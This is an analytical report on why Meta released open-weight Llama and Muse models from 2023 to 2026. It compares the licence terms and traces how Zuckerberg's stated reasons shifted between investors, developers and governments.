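# Why Meta Said It Released Open-Weight AI Models, and How Its Reasons Changed, 2023 to 2026

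## What has Meta released, and how open was it?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and produce code. From February 2023 to April 2025, its main models were the Llama family, and outsiders could download almost all of those it announced. In April 2026 Meta launched a second family, Muse, with a model that nobody outside the company could download. Since August 2026 it has released some Muse models for download but kept the strongest to itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has explained these choices many times, and his explanations have changed. Judging them requires knowing what Meta released each time and on what terms, because the word "open" has covered some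 very different arrangements.

### Weights, and the ways to release them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, stored in practice as a very large file. Muse Glimmer, a small Meta model from August 2026, has 30 billion weights, which would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta's engineers stored each weight in four bits and, with other savings, brought the total under 20 gigabytes, which fits on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking Meta, train it further on their own data, or remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot take the file back.

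An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence. The training data and code may stay private, as Llama's mostly did. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's products or a paid API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that someone else runs. The developer of a closed model sets the price, can monitor the requests and can cut a customer off. The term "open source" is disputed. Meta has generally used it for its open-weight releases, but the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines it more strictly.

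Distillation means training a smaller or newer model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from its larger closed model, Muse Spark, using a method that Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes as logit distillation. A language model scores every possible next word or word fragment, and these scores determine how probable each one is. In logit distillation, the small model learns to match all of these scores, which carry far more information than the one word the large model picks. Outsiders with the weights can get all the scores, while those with only an API usually get just the words, and this is one reason Meta's licences have covered outputs in such detail.

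### The releases

| Date | Model | Weights | Access | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | Approved researchers; leaked about a week later | Non-commercial research licence |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Download | Llama 2 Community License |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Download | Llama 3 Community License |
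| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | Download | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| 25 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 billion (text); 11 and 90 billion (text and images) | Download; no licence to the image models for EU residents and firms | Llama 3.2 Community License |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 109 and 400 billion, 17 billion active in each | Download; same EU exclusion | Llama 4 Community License |
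| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Not published at launch | Meta's app and website; private API preview | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Not published at launch | Meta's API and its coding tool, Muse Code | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion, 42 billion active | Download | Muse Model License |

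"Active" weights are those a model uses to process any one word or fragment. Muse Spark Open uses about a twentieth of its weights at a time, which reduces the computation per word, but a machine still has to hold all 816 billion in memory.

The original LLaMA was not open to the public, although *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), like most accounts, dates the open-weight Llama family to its release in February 2023. Meta decided case by case on applications from academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Early in March 2023 somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a shared download with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted or linked to copies. It also told The Verge that some people had tried to get round the approval process,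 and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

Less than five months later, Meta released Llama 2 to nearly everyone, for commercial use. The leak may well have made that decision easier, since it showed what outside programmers would do with the weights and some of the feared harm had already been done. But Meta had been moving toward open releases before the leak. In May 2022 it released OPT, an earlier set of language models, with the smaller versions free to download for research and the largest available on request. The order of events doesn't show whether the leak led Meta to release Llama 2 so widely or whether Meta would have done so anyway.

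From Llama 2 to Llama 4, Meta usually posted a model's weights the same day it announced the model. The one conspicuous exception was Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights that Meta previewed with Llama 4 and never released. Meta was therefore already keeping its largest announced model private a year before it launched Muse.

Meta launched Muse Spark without open weights. It offered the model on its own website and in the Meta AI app, and opened a private API preview to "select users". The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as Meta's first AI model without open weights, which is fair if we count only the main language models Meta had launched since Llama 2. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time.) Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said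 on the day of the launch that the Muse family would include new open source models. In July Meta opened a public API for an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, at $1.25 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $4.25 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) noted that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its AI models.

Muse Glimmer followed in August, sixteen months after Llama 4, and Meta said at the time that it also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out at the start of September, Meta would not say whether it would release that model's weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

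Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Meta offered the first through its API and Muse Code, and the second to Muse Code subscribers. It wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Three days after releasing Wonder, Meta posted the weights of Muse Spark Open. This model was Muse Spark 1.2, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the announcement by PyTorch, the software project whose tools Meta used for the release. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 by then, so the open model was behind both that version and the Wonder series.

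The released model also differed slightly from the one Meta's own customers had been using. Meta gave it extra safety training because a downloaded model runs without the filters that surround Meta's services. This training seems to have reduced the model's performance only a little. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, put the drop at one point on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

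Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) emphasizes the freedom to run advanced models at home, and its demonstration used two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes and just fits in their combined memory, but it would not fit at the more usual two bytes. Most users will reach it through one of the hosting companies that Meta lists, such as Together AI or Fireworks, and will in effect be using an API. Unlike with a closed model, several companies can compete to supply it, and a customer who dislikes all of them can still take the file elsewhere.

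### What the licences allow

Meta wrote its own licence for each Llama generation. With some exceptions, every licence from Llama 2 on lets users run, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, including for commercial use.

The best-known restriction is the limit on very large companies. Under section 2 of the Llama 2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users, counting its affiliates, had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. Meta counted users only in the calendar month before the release date, so a start-up that later grew past 700 million could keep using Llama 2, while companies already over the limit, such as Google and ByteDance, needed Meta's permission to start. Very few companies were over the limit, and they were mostly Meta's competitors. Meta kept the clause through Llama 4, resetting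 the date each time. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* also exempts from section 2 anyone who receives the model only as part of a finished product.

In July 2024, Meta loosened its rule on using Llama to train other models. The Llama 2 licence had let users build products on the model but barred them from using it or its outputs to improve any other large language model, except Llama 2's own derivatives. Llama 3 had the same rule. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1, whose release included the 405-billion-weight model, the one whose outputs were most worth training on. Anyone who used Llama 3.1 or its outputs to train a model and then distributed that model now had to begin its name with "Llama", as Nvidia did with its Llama-3.1-Nemotron models. This naming requirement also gave Meta inexpensive advertising.

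From Llama 3 on, the licences also required products built on the model to carry a "Built with" notice. Every user also had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibited military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. Meta made an exception in November 2024, when it announced that American government agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama.

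Meta began restricting rights by location with Llama 3.2. Its use policy withheld the rights to the multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would hold back multimodal models because the European regulatory environment was unpredictable. The exclusion covered two of the four Llama 3.2 models. The Llama 4 policy used the same wording, which covered both models Meta released because both were multimodal.

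Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that Meta did not write. Anyone can use, change, redistribute and sell the model, as long as they keep the notices and mark their changes. The licence has no user limit or use policy. It is the most permissive licence in the table, and it covers the smallest Muse model.

For Muse Spark Open, Meta returned to its own licence, which it said had "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) set out the main terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over a 12-month period. Products must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military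 and critical infrastructure uses.

Lambert described the revenue limit differently, as $20 million a month across a company's entire business. A host with revenue of $100 million a year would need an agreement on Riley's account but not on Lambert's. Riley's version is more specific, and Lambert may have had in mind the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, whose licence for its Kimi K2 model did use a figure of $20 million a month. On either account, the new clause sets a revenue limit that a successful hosting company could reach a year or two after it starts, whereas the Llama clause excluded a few giants by counting their users on one fixed date. Meta seems to have become less worried about who uses its model and more interested in who makes money by reselling it.

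The Muse licence has also reopened the question of outputs. Lambert reads its conditions as covering whatever the model produces and any model derived from it, which leaves developers unsure whether they can safely use the model's text as training data. He does not list an EU exclusion among the restrictions. He expects many people to ignore the licence, says that almost nobody complies with "Built with" rules, and thinks Meta will pursue only flagrant violations. No court has tested the terms, however, and a large company with a legal department may be more careful than the developers he has in mind.

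### The quarrel over "open source"

When Meta announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, the Open Source Initiative objected within days. Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, welcomed the wider access but wrote that the licence did not meet the Open Source Definition, the organisation's ten-point test for software licences. The licence failed on two points: the 700-million-user clause discriminates against persons or groups, and Meta's use policy restricts fields of endeavour by ruling out a list of them. The EU exclusion, which came a year later, is if anything a plainer breach of the first point, since it depends on where a person lives.

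Those arguments concern only the licence. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a broader definition for AI systems, based on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share the system. *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), also from the Initiative, still uses those four freedoms to summarise the term. To make them possible in practice, the definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, and some open-source advocates criticised it for that. Llama fails the requirements for data information and training code as well as the one for the licence.

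In response, Meta spokesperson Faith Eischen told The Verge that the company agreed with the Open Source Initiative on many things but not on this. She said that there was no single definition of open source AI, that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models, and that Llama's licence and use policy helped keep people safe.

The first part of this reply is reasonable for most practical purposes. Programmers change ordinary software by editing its source code, but most people who want to change a language model start from its weights, and few could afford to repeat the training even with the code and data. This answers the objection about training data and code, but not the older objection about the licence. The definition of open source was settled long before language models, and Meta's terms clearly fall outside it. Safety could justify the use policy at most, since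 requiring a company with 800 million users to ask Meta's permission makes nobody safer.

The "open source" label has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences have restrictions triggered by the number of users, as Llama's does. This exclusion makes no difference for the largest models because, as Constantin observed, the exemption doesn't cover frontier models.

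Meta has since become more careful with its terms in places. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, it calls the model "open-weight" throughout and uses "open-source" only for a third-party app. Zuckerberg still wrote about "American open source models" in his August 2026 essay.

### Where Meta's reasons are on record

Most of the evidence about Meta's motives comes from its public statements, which it made to audiences that wanted to hear different things. A reason is stronger evidence if Meta gave it to several audiences, and stronger still if those audiences would have preferred a different reason.

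On quarterly earnings calls, executives read prepared remarks to shareholders and analysts and then take questions. American securities law makes it risky to misstate a material fact on these calls, but it gives forecasts considerable protection. A statement that Meta already uses outside improvements to its models is therefore better evidence than a prediction that openness will save money. Investors want to know how spending will pay off, so commercial reasons are bound to dominate, and the absence of more idealistic reasons is weak evidence that Meta had none.

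Zuckerberg's letters and essays are for developers, the general public and, increasingly, governments. They are the best record of Meta's official position when he wrote them, because he chose the words and can be held to them. They are also advocacy, and a company that wants something from a government will pick reasons that governments like. In his 6,500-word essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg asked the US government to remove hurdles for American open models. Nolan described the essay as part of "a coordinated media blitz" that included a newspaper opinion piece and selected interviews.

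Interviews, such as the long one Zuckerberg gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, mostly reach people in or near the technology industry. The interviewer can ask what would change his mind, so he tends to mention conditions and exceptions there. But some answers may be offhand, and one remark should not outweigh a position that Meta has repeated for years.

Release notes, model cards and licences are for the developers who will use the model. They are the most reliable source for what Meta did, since anyone can download the file and read the terms, but they usually contain the least about its reasons. Meta did give a reason when it announced Muse Spark Open, saying it was sharing its work "because we want everyone to have access to the best models", though three days earlier it had released two better models without their weights.

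## What reasons did Meta give from 2023 to the July 2024 letter?

Meta's first reason for sharing Llama was scientific. In its announcement of the original LLaMA on 24 February 2023, Meta told AI researchers that hardly anyone outside a few large companies could afford to train or run a large language model. Researchers without access could not find out why the models behaved as they did, which Meta said was slowing work on known faults such as bias, toxic language and misinformation. Meta offered LLaMA as a remedy because its smaller versions needed much less computing power. Fortune (2023) noted that outsiders would be able to see how the system worked and adapt it, and that Meta was not using it in its own products.

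The team that built LLaMA had also kept a wider release possible by training it only on publicly available data. They said this made the work "compatible with open-sourcing", unlike DeepMind's Chinchilla, Google's PaLM or OpenAI's GPT-3. The trade news site The Stack (2023) quoted that line two months later, when Zuckerberg began to talk about opening more.

Meta nonetheless made researchers apply for the weights, and said in its announcement that this was to prevent misuse. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". He was referring to Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts that Meta put online in November 2022. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Galactica cited research papers that did not exist and wrote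 about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. So Meta's caution in February 2023 had at least as much to do with its reputation as with any danger specific to LLaMA.

Meta next let companies, such as banks and software firms, use the weights free of charge. Research access explains little of this decision, because researchers could already apply for the weights and helping them didn't require giving businesses free use. Meta needed a business reason, and it began to set one out to its shareholders.

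### PyTorch and the servers

Meta first gave its reasons on the earnings call of 26 April 2023, when LLaMA was still officially for researchers only. According to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), Zuckerberg told investors that most companies training large language models kept them closed because of their business models. He saw an opportunity for Meta to help create an open ecosystem, meaning the tools, chips, hosting services and modified models that others build around a widely used model.

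Eric Sheridan, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what that would involve. In his answer, Zuckerberg distinguished between products and infrastructure. Meta has never published the code of Facebook or Instagram, but it has long given away much of the software and many of the hardware designs they run on. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and software to other businesses, so they have a reason to keep their infrastructure proprietary. Meta had no such cloud business to protect. He said it was "playing a different game", and it stood to gain if the rest of the industry adopted the tools it used.

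On every call up to July 2024, he cited at least one of two precedents. One was PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta had developed and released for building and training AI models. Outside developers use the same toolkit as Meta's engineers, so their improvements already fit Meta's systems and Meta can adopt them with little extra work. The other was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published designs for its servers and data centres since 2011. Meta benefits from this project mostly through scale, because when other companies order equipment built to the same designs, manufacturers produce more of it and Meta pays less.

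A language model is not much like either of these. A programmer who finds a fault in PyTorch can correct the code and send the correction back for everyone to use. Nobody can correct a model's weights in quite that way. An outsider who trains Llama further produces a separate model, which may be better at law or Portuguese, and Meta can learn from the method but has no routine way to merge the result into its own version. Outsiders can more easily contribute to the software and chip design that surround the model. Such contributions may or may not have lowered Meta's costs, but in April 2023 Meta could not yet show that the comparison held, because it had not released a Llama model to the public.

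Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's plan was unfinished. When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Meta might build other businesses on its open models, such as APIs, Zuckerberg replied that he mainly saw a "backend infrastructure advantage", that he hoped other opportunities would follow and that there was "a lot to figure out". He also noted that only researchers had LLaMA and said he hoped to make later work more open. The business newsletter Stratechery interpreted these remarks as both excited and apprehensive. It saw Meta's mix of licences at the time as further evidence that the company sensed an opportunity but didn't know how to use it.

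### How Meta decided to release Llama 2

The argument inside Meta lasted until midsummer. According to Goldman, Meta's leaders were surprised by how many developers wanted a strong model they could control after LLaMA leaked. A law firm could train and own its own version, and a health care company could check that the model's handling of data complied with American privacy law. LeCun told Goldman that people wrote in to say Meta had to open the model because it could create an entire industry. Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, received such messages, and the leaders began holding weekly calls to discuss what to do about the next version.

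LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, FAIR, wanted a wide release because they believed it would make the model more powerful sooner and at lower cost. Other executives asked how Meta could charge customers who were used to a free product, and what its legal position would be if somebody used the model for hacking. They could also point to criticism of Galactica and LLaMA. In June 2023 two American senators had written to Zuckerberg about LLaMA, warning of fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations.

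Zuckerberg consulted people on all sides, according to Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, and made the decision himself. LeCun remembered Zuckerberg saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

Goldman's account calls for some caution because it relied on Meta executives looking back after more than a year, when Llama had become a success. LeCun was also not neutral, since he had asked whether Facebook would open its work before he agreed to join in 2013. But Zuckerberg had told investors much the same thing in July 2023, eight days after Llama 2's release. He said LLaMA's adoption had vastly exceeded his expectations and had spurred Meta to make Llama 2. A model available only to approved researchers could not easily have spread that far, so much of that adoption must have run on leaked copies. The leak therefore probably did push Meta towards Llama 2, by showing how many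 people wanted the weights.

Goldman's account also includes a reason that Meta did not give in public at the time, which is that openness could help a company badly behind its rivals catch up. That motive would weaken as Meta caught up, while the reasons Zuckerberg gave in public would apply just as well to a company in the lead.

Zuckerberg first gave those reasons in a short Facebook post on 18 July 2023. He wrote that open source drives innovation because many more developers can build with the technology, and that it improves safety and security because more people can examine the software and fix the problems they find. He cited PyTorch and Open Compute again and concluded that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress". He did not mention costs or hiring. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted the release with the approach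 of OpenAI, which had once published its models but later considered doing so "just not wise".

### What investors heard in 2023

On the 26 July call, Zuckerberg kept the post's reasons and added others that shareholders would care about. Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023) is the fullest record of his early thinking, because questions from four analysts led him to the subject or close to it.

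He expected three benefits. Outsiders would find and fix weaknesses, and Meta could put the fixes into its own products. Outsiders would also make the model cheaper to run. After the first LLaMA came out, outside programmers had made progress with quantization, a method of storing each weight in fewer bits that Meta later used for Muse Glimmer. Meta was spending so much on AI hardware that similar work could save it a lot of money. Finally, the release would help Meta recruit, since many of the best engineers want to work at the company that makes the tools everybody else uses, and new employees would already know those tools.

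Sheridan asked whether Llama might turn Meta into a supplier to other businesses. Zuckerberg said Meta had chosen Microsoft as a partner because it did not plan to build a cloud service itself. He explained that the licence made the largest companies ask for permission because he thought Meta should get "some portion of the revenue" if a company like Microsoft, Amazon or Google was going to resell Llama as a service. Meta had begun to make such deals, but he did not expect the sums to be large soon. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that investors should not expect a separate line of revenue from Llama.

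Zuckerberg presented the 700-million-user limit to investors as a way to charge resellers. The idea behind the revenue limit in the 2026 Muse Spark Open licence dates back to Meta's first commercial release.

Youssef Squali of Truist asked whether open or closed models would win. Zuckerberg answered that both would last, partly because many companies existed to build a model and sell access to it, and openness would undermine them. "That is not our business model," he said. The other reason was that some people believed models past a certain level of capability would be too dangerous to hand to everyone. He thought that some of them were sincere and that others had a commercial interest in closed models, and he was sure that no existing model had reached that level. But Meta had deliberately avoided promising to open everything it made in the future. If models crossed "some kind of critical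 threshold", releasing them might no longer be right.

Within eight days of releasing Llama 2, Meta had thus told its shareholders that its openness was conditional. Zuckerberg didn't say what the threshold was or who would decide whether a model had crossed it.

The October call added less. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what Meta stood to gain strategically as more people adopted open models, and Zuckerberg cited an industry standard, security, lower running costs and hiring (Meta, 2023). He was more specific about hiring than before, saying that some people want their work to reach as many users as possible, and Meta could offer them products with billions of users, while a dedicated researcher might prefer to build what the rest of the field adopts as its standard. He also said that a competitor with Llama would still not have Meta's products, because much of the "secret sauce" lay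 in product-specific software on top of the model and in further training on Meta's internal data.

### The investor case in full

On 1 February 2024, Meta raised the top of its 2024 capital spending forecast by $2 billion, making the range $30 billion to $37 billion. Zuckerberg expected the company to have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by December, and total computing power equal to around 600,000 of them. Meta was training Llama 3, which it intended to give away. This time Zuckerberg explained why without waiting for an analyst to ask. In the prepared remarks in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), he acknowledged that people had questions about how Meta benefited, then set out his reasons in order.

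He began with Meta's long-standing strategy of opening general infrastructure, including Llama, while keeping its own product implementations proprietary. He said open-source software is typically safer, more secure and cheaper to run because a community keeps examining and improving it, and that lower computing costs help Meta along with everyone else. Such software also often becomes an industry standard, and when other companies build on the same foundations, Meta can integrate their innovations into its products more easily. He called this benefit subtle, but thought the ability to learn and improve quickly was a huge advantage. Openness was also popular with developers and researchers, which helped Meta recruit.

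He also argued that Meta would lose little by giving Llama away. A competitor that downloaded Llama would still have to do a lot of work to turn it into a product, and it would lack Meta's unique data and product integrations. Later in the same remarks, he said people had publicly posted hundreds of billions of images and tens of billions of videos on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta estimated was more data than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. He thought feedback from hundreds of millions of people using AI in Meta's apps would matter even more. He also said other open-source models would be available anyway. Overall, he found "mostly advantages to being the open source leader".

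The availability of other open models supports one half of the argument and weakens the other. If a rival can get a comparable model free elsewhere, keeping Llama closed does not deprive it of one. That was a fair description of early 2024, when the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba, among others, had released capable models for download. But if developers have several good open models to choose from, they may standardise on another company's, and Meta would then lose much of the benefit it hoped to get from an industry standard. Zuckerberg's answer was that Meta had to be the leader. His case for openness therefore depended on Llama staying ahead of the other free models, and he did not explain what a company in second or third place would gain from openness.

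Most of his evidence was also indirect. He said without qualification that open-sourcing improves Meta's models, but gave no example. His other statements were about what open-source software "typically" or "often" does. By February 2024 he had offered investors two precedents from other kinds of technology and the one example of quantization from the previous summer. This made the strategy plausible, but it was much less evidence than a company would normally want before spending billions of dollars. That November, Abhishek Nagaraj, a professor at Berkeley's business school, still told Goldman that the strategy was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms.

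### Two conditions in April 2024

Zuckerberg said more about the limits of the policy in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a model that had cost $10 billion to train. Zuckerberg replied that it would, as long as doing so was helping Meta. He said he was strongly inclined towards openness but had not committed to releasing everything. Meta would withhold a model, he said, if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

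When Patel pressed him on what such a change would look like, Zuckerberg said it was hard to specify in advance. He said every product can behave badly in some ways, and that he was concerned with bad behaviour Meta could not mitigate. This is a slightly clearer version of the condition from the July 2023 call. It was probably a real part of his thinking, since he gave it to investors and to a technical audience nine months apart, and neither had much reason to want it. It was also vague enough to leave the decision entirely with Meta.

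He mentioned a commercial limit in the same conversation. Meta opens its infrastructure but not its products, and he could imagine the model itself becoming more of the product. Giving it away would then be a harder economic decision, because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think AI had reached that stage.

A week later, on 24 April, Meta told shareholders about the benefits of open release but mentioned neither condition. In Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg said he expected open-source contributions to keep improving Llama. He thought cost efficiency was one of the main areas where outsiders would help, as they had with Open Compute. Meta also raised its spending forecast again, to between $35 billion and $40 billion, and warned that its new AI products might not make much money for several years.

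He then listed ways they eventually could. Meta might expand business messaging, put ads or paid content into conversations with its AI, or let people pay "to use bigger AI models and access more compute". The last option is in some tension with the claim that selling access to models was not Meta's business, although a subscription to a better assistant inside WhatsApp is a different product from an API for developers. But people would have less reason to pay Meta for its biggest model if any hosting company could offer them the same one.

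### The letter of 23 July 2024

Zuckerberg published his most complete argument, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, with the release of Llama 3.1. He opened by comparing AI to operating systems. The big technology companies once each had their own closed version of Unix, and few people expected anything else to match them. Linux, which anyone could modify, was at first only cheaper and more flexible. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than the closed versions, and it now runs most cloud computing and most mobile phones. He expected AI to develop the same way, with Llama in Linux's role.

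The letter has three main headings, each for a different beneficiary. Under the first, on developers, Zuckerberg listed what he said he heard from programmers, chief executives and government officials. They wanted to train and adapt their own models without depending on a supplier who could change the model, alter the terms or stop serving them. They had sensitive data that they could not send to somebody else's API. They also wanted to invest in whatever would be the long-term standard, and they needed something affordable. He claimed that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own equipment for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. This part is a sales pitch, but most of it follows directly from what open weights are, since a hospital, for example, can keep its data in the building by running a model on its own machines.

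Under the second heading, on Meta, Zuckerberg first argued that the company needed permanent access to the best technology without being locked into a competitor's closed system. He said his years of building apps under Apple's rules had convinced him of this. He then answered the objection that Meta was giving away a technical advantage. He argued that Llama could develop the surrounding tools, efficiency improvements and chip support Meta wanted only if other companies used it too, and that competition was so close that any single release gave away little. He added that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models, and that it had benefited from earlier open-source projects, including Open Compute, which had saved it billions of dollars.

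The letter's third section, on how open models affect the world, goes furthest beyond what Meta had said on earnings calls. Zuckerberg wrote that open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely, keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and be safer than closed models. He also disagreed with people who wanted American companies to close their models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail because China was good at espionage and a model's weights fit on a portable drive, so closure would mostly hurt American start-ups, universities and small businesses.

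Much of this is a statement of values, and no later event could show it to be wrong. Six of the premises are more definite:

1. Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. They were not: the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 trailed the best closed models, and it never released the largest one, Behemoth.
2. A valuable ecosystem needs users besides Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that if Meta were the only company using Llama, it would do no better than the makers of closed Unix had.
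3. Releasing any one model gives away little, because the next best models are close behind it. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler thought this a good argument for the race as it stood in 2024, but expected the pace to slow eventually. A lead that lasts for years is worth more than one that lasts for months.
4. Selling access to models is not Meta's business, so openness does not undercut its revenue. This premise describes a choice of Meta's own, and Meta was free to change it.
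5. Open models are safer than closed ones, because more people can examine them and because wide access lets large institutions keep small malicious groups in check.
6. Closing American models would not keep them out of China's hands.

The business argument depends most on the fourth premise. A company that sells access to a model and also gives the model away competes with itself, even if it has a large ecosystem or only a narrow technical lead. If the fifth or sixth premise is false, Meta may still profit from openness, but the public has less reason to welcome it.

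In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg left out the conditions he had described to Patel three months earlier. He wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI and that it tested models before each release to reduce risks, but he did not say that a test might lead Meta to withhold a model. The developers he was asking to build their companies on Llama had a particular interest in knowing that Meta might stop releasing models, though he may have thought this was obvious.

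### What shareholders heard a week later

On 31 July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg summarized the letter for investors. He covered its third heading in one sentence, saying that open source would be safer, speed up innovation and create more widely shared prosperity. He then spent most of his time on "Meta's own interests".

| Reason | Investors, April 2023 to April 2024 | Letter, 23 July 2024 | Investors, 31 July 2024 |
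|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tools and improvements make Llama more useful to Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide use lowers Meta's costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside scrutiny makes the models safer | Yes | Yes, at length | In one clause |
| Openness helps Meta recruit | Yes | No | No |
| Selling access to models is not Meta's business | Yes | Yes | Implied, since Meta sees no need to sell a cloud service |
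| Meta avoids depending on a competitor | Only as a reason for building headsets | Yes, naming Apple | Yes, without naming Apple |
| Closing models would not keep them from China | No | Yes | No |
| Meta might hold back a dangerous model | Yes, in July 2023 | No | No |

In July 2024, the main new reason investors heard for releasing Llama was independence from competitors, but they already knew the complaint behind it. A year earlier, Justin Post of Bank of America had asked about the losses of Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses. Zuckerberg defended them by saying that Apple and others did not allow Meta to build many of the features it wanted. He now made the same complaint to explain why Meta gave away a language model, objecting to being limited to "what competitors will let us do". He may have given this reason for two such different projects because he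 believes it deeply, or because it was an easy argument to reuse.

Zuckerberg had called recruitment "a very big deal" in February, but he didn't mention it in the letter or on the call. Leaving it out of the letter makes sense, because developers have no stake in whom Meta hires. Investors do, so its absence from the call is harder to explain. He gave them no sign that he had stopped believing in it, and he may have run out of time.

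The argument about China appeared only where governments were likely to read it. Zuckerberg wrote the letter while politicians were considering rules for the largest models, including a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on their developers. In the letter, he predicted that governments would decide to support open source. Shareholders would also have had an interest in this, since new rules could have stopped Meta's releases. He did not make the China argument to them, which suggests that he saw it mainly as an answer to critics and that Meta would have opened Llama without it.

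The business reasons do better by the same standard. Zuckerberg told investors, developers and a podcast audience that Meta wanted outsiders to improve the tools around Llama, and he gave this reason from the first call to the last. He put it more strongly on 31 July, when Ron Josey of Citi asked what Meta could sell to other companies, given that it had no public cloud. Zuckerberg listed what outsiders were adding to Llama, such as ways to distil it into smaller models, adapt it and run it more cheaply on particular chips. He said Meta could not do all of that alone, and that Llama would have been less valuable for Meta's own products if the company had kept it "within our walls". He named Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Databricks as companies supporting the release, and he wanted developers to be able to get Llama from any of them.

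He expected the arrangement to last. Meta was already working on Llama 4, which would need almost ten times as much computing power as Llama 3. He aimed to make it the most advanced model in the industry. When Nowak asked how Meta would ensure its spending earned a healthy return, Li said she expected generative AI to bring in new revenue over time "while we're also open sourcing subsequent generations of Llama".

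## Why did Meta stop promising to open its best models?

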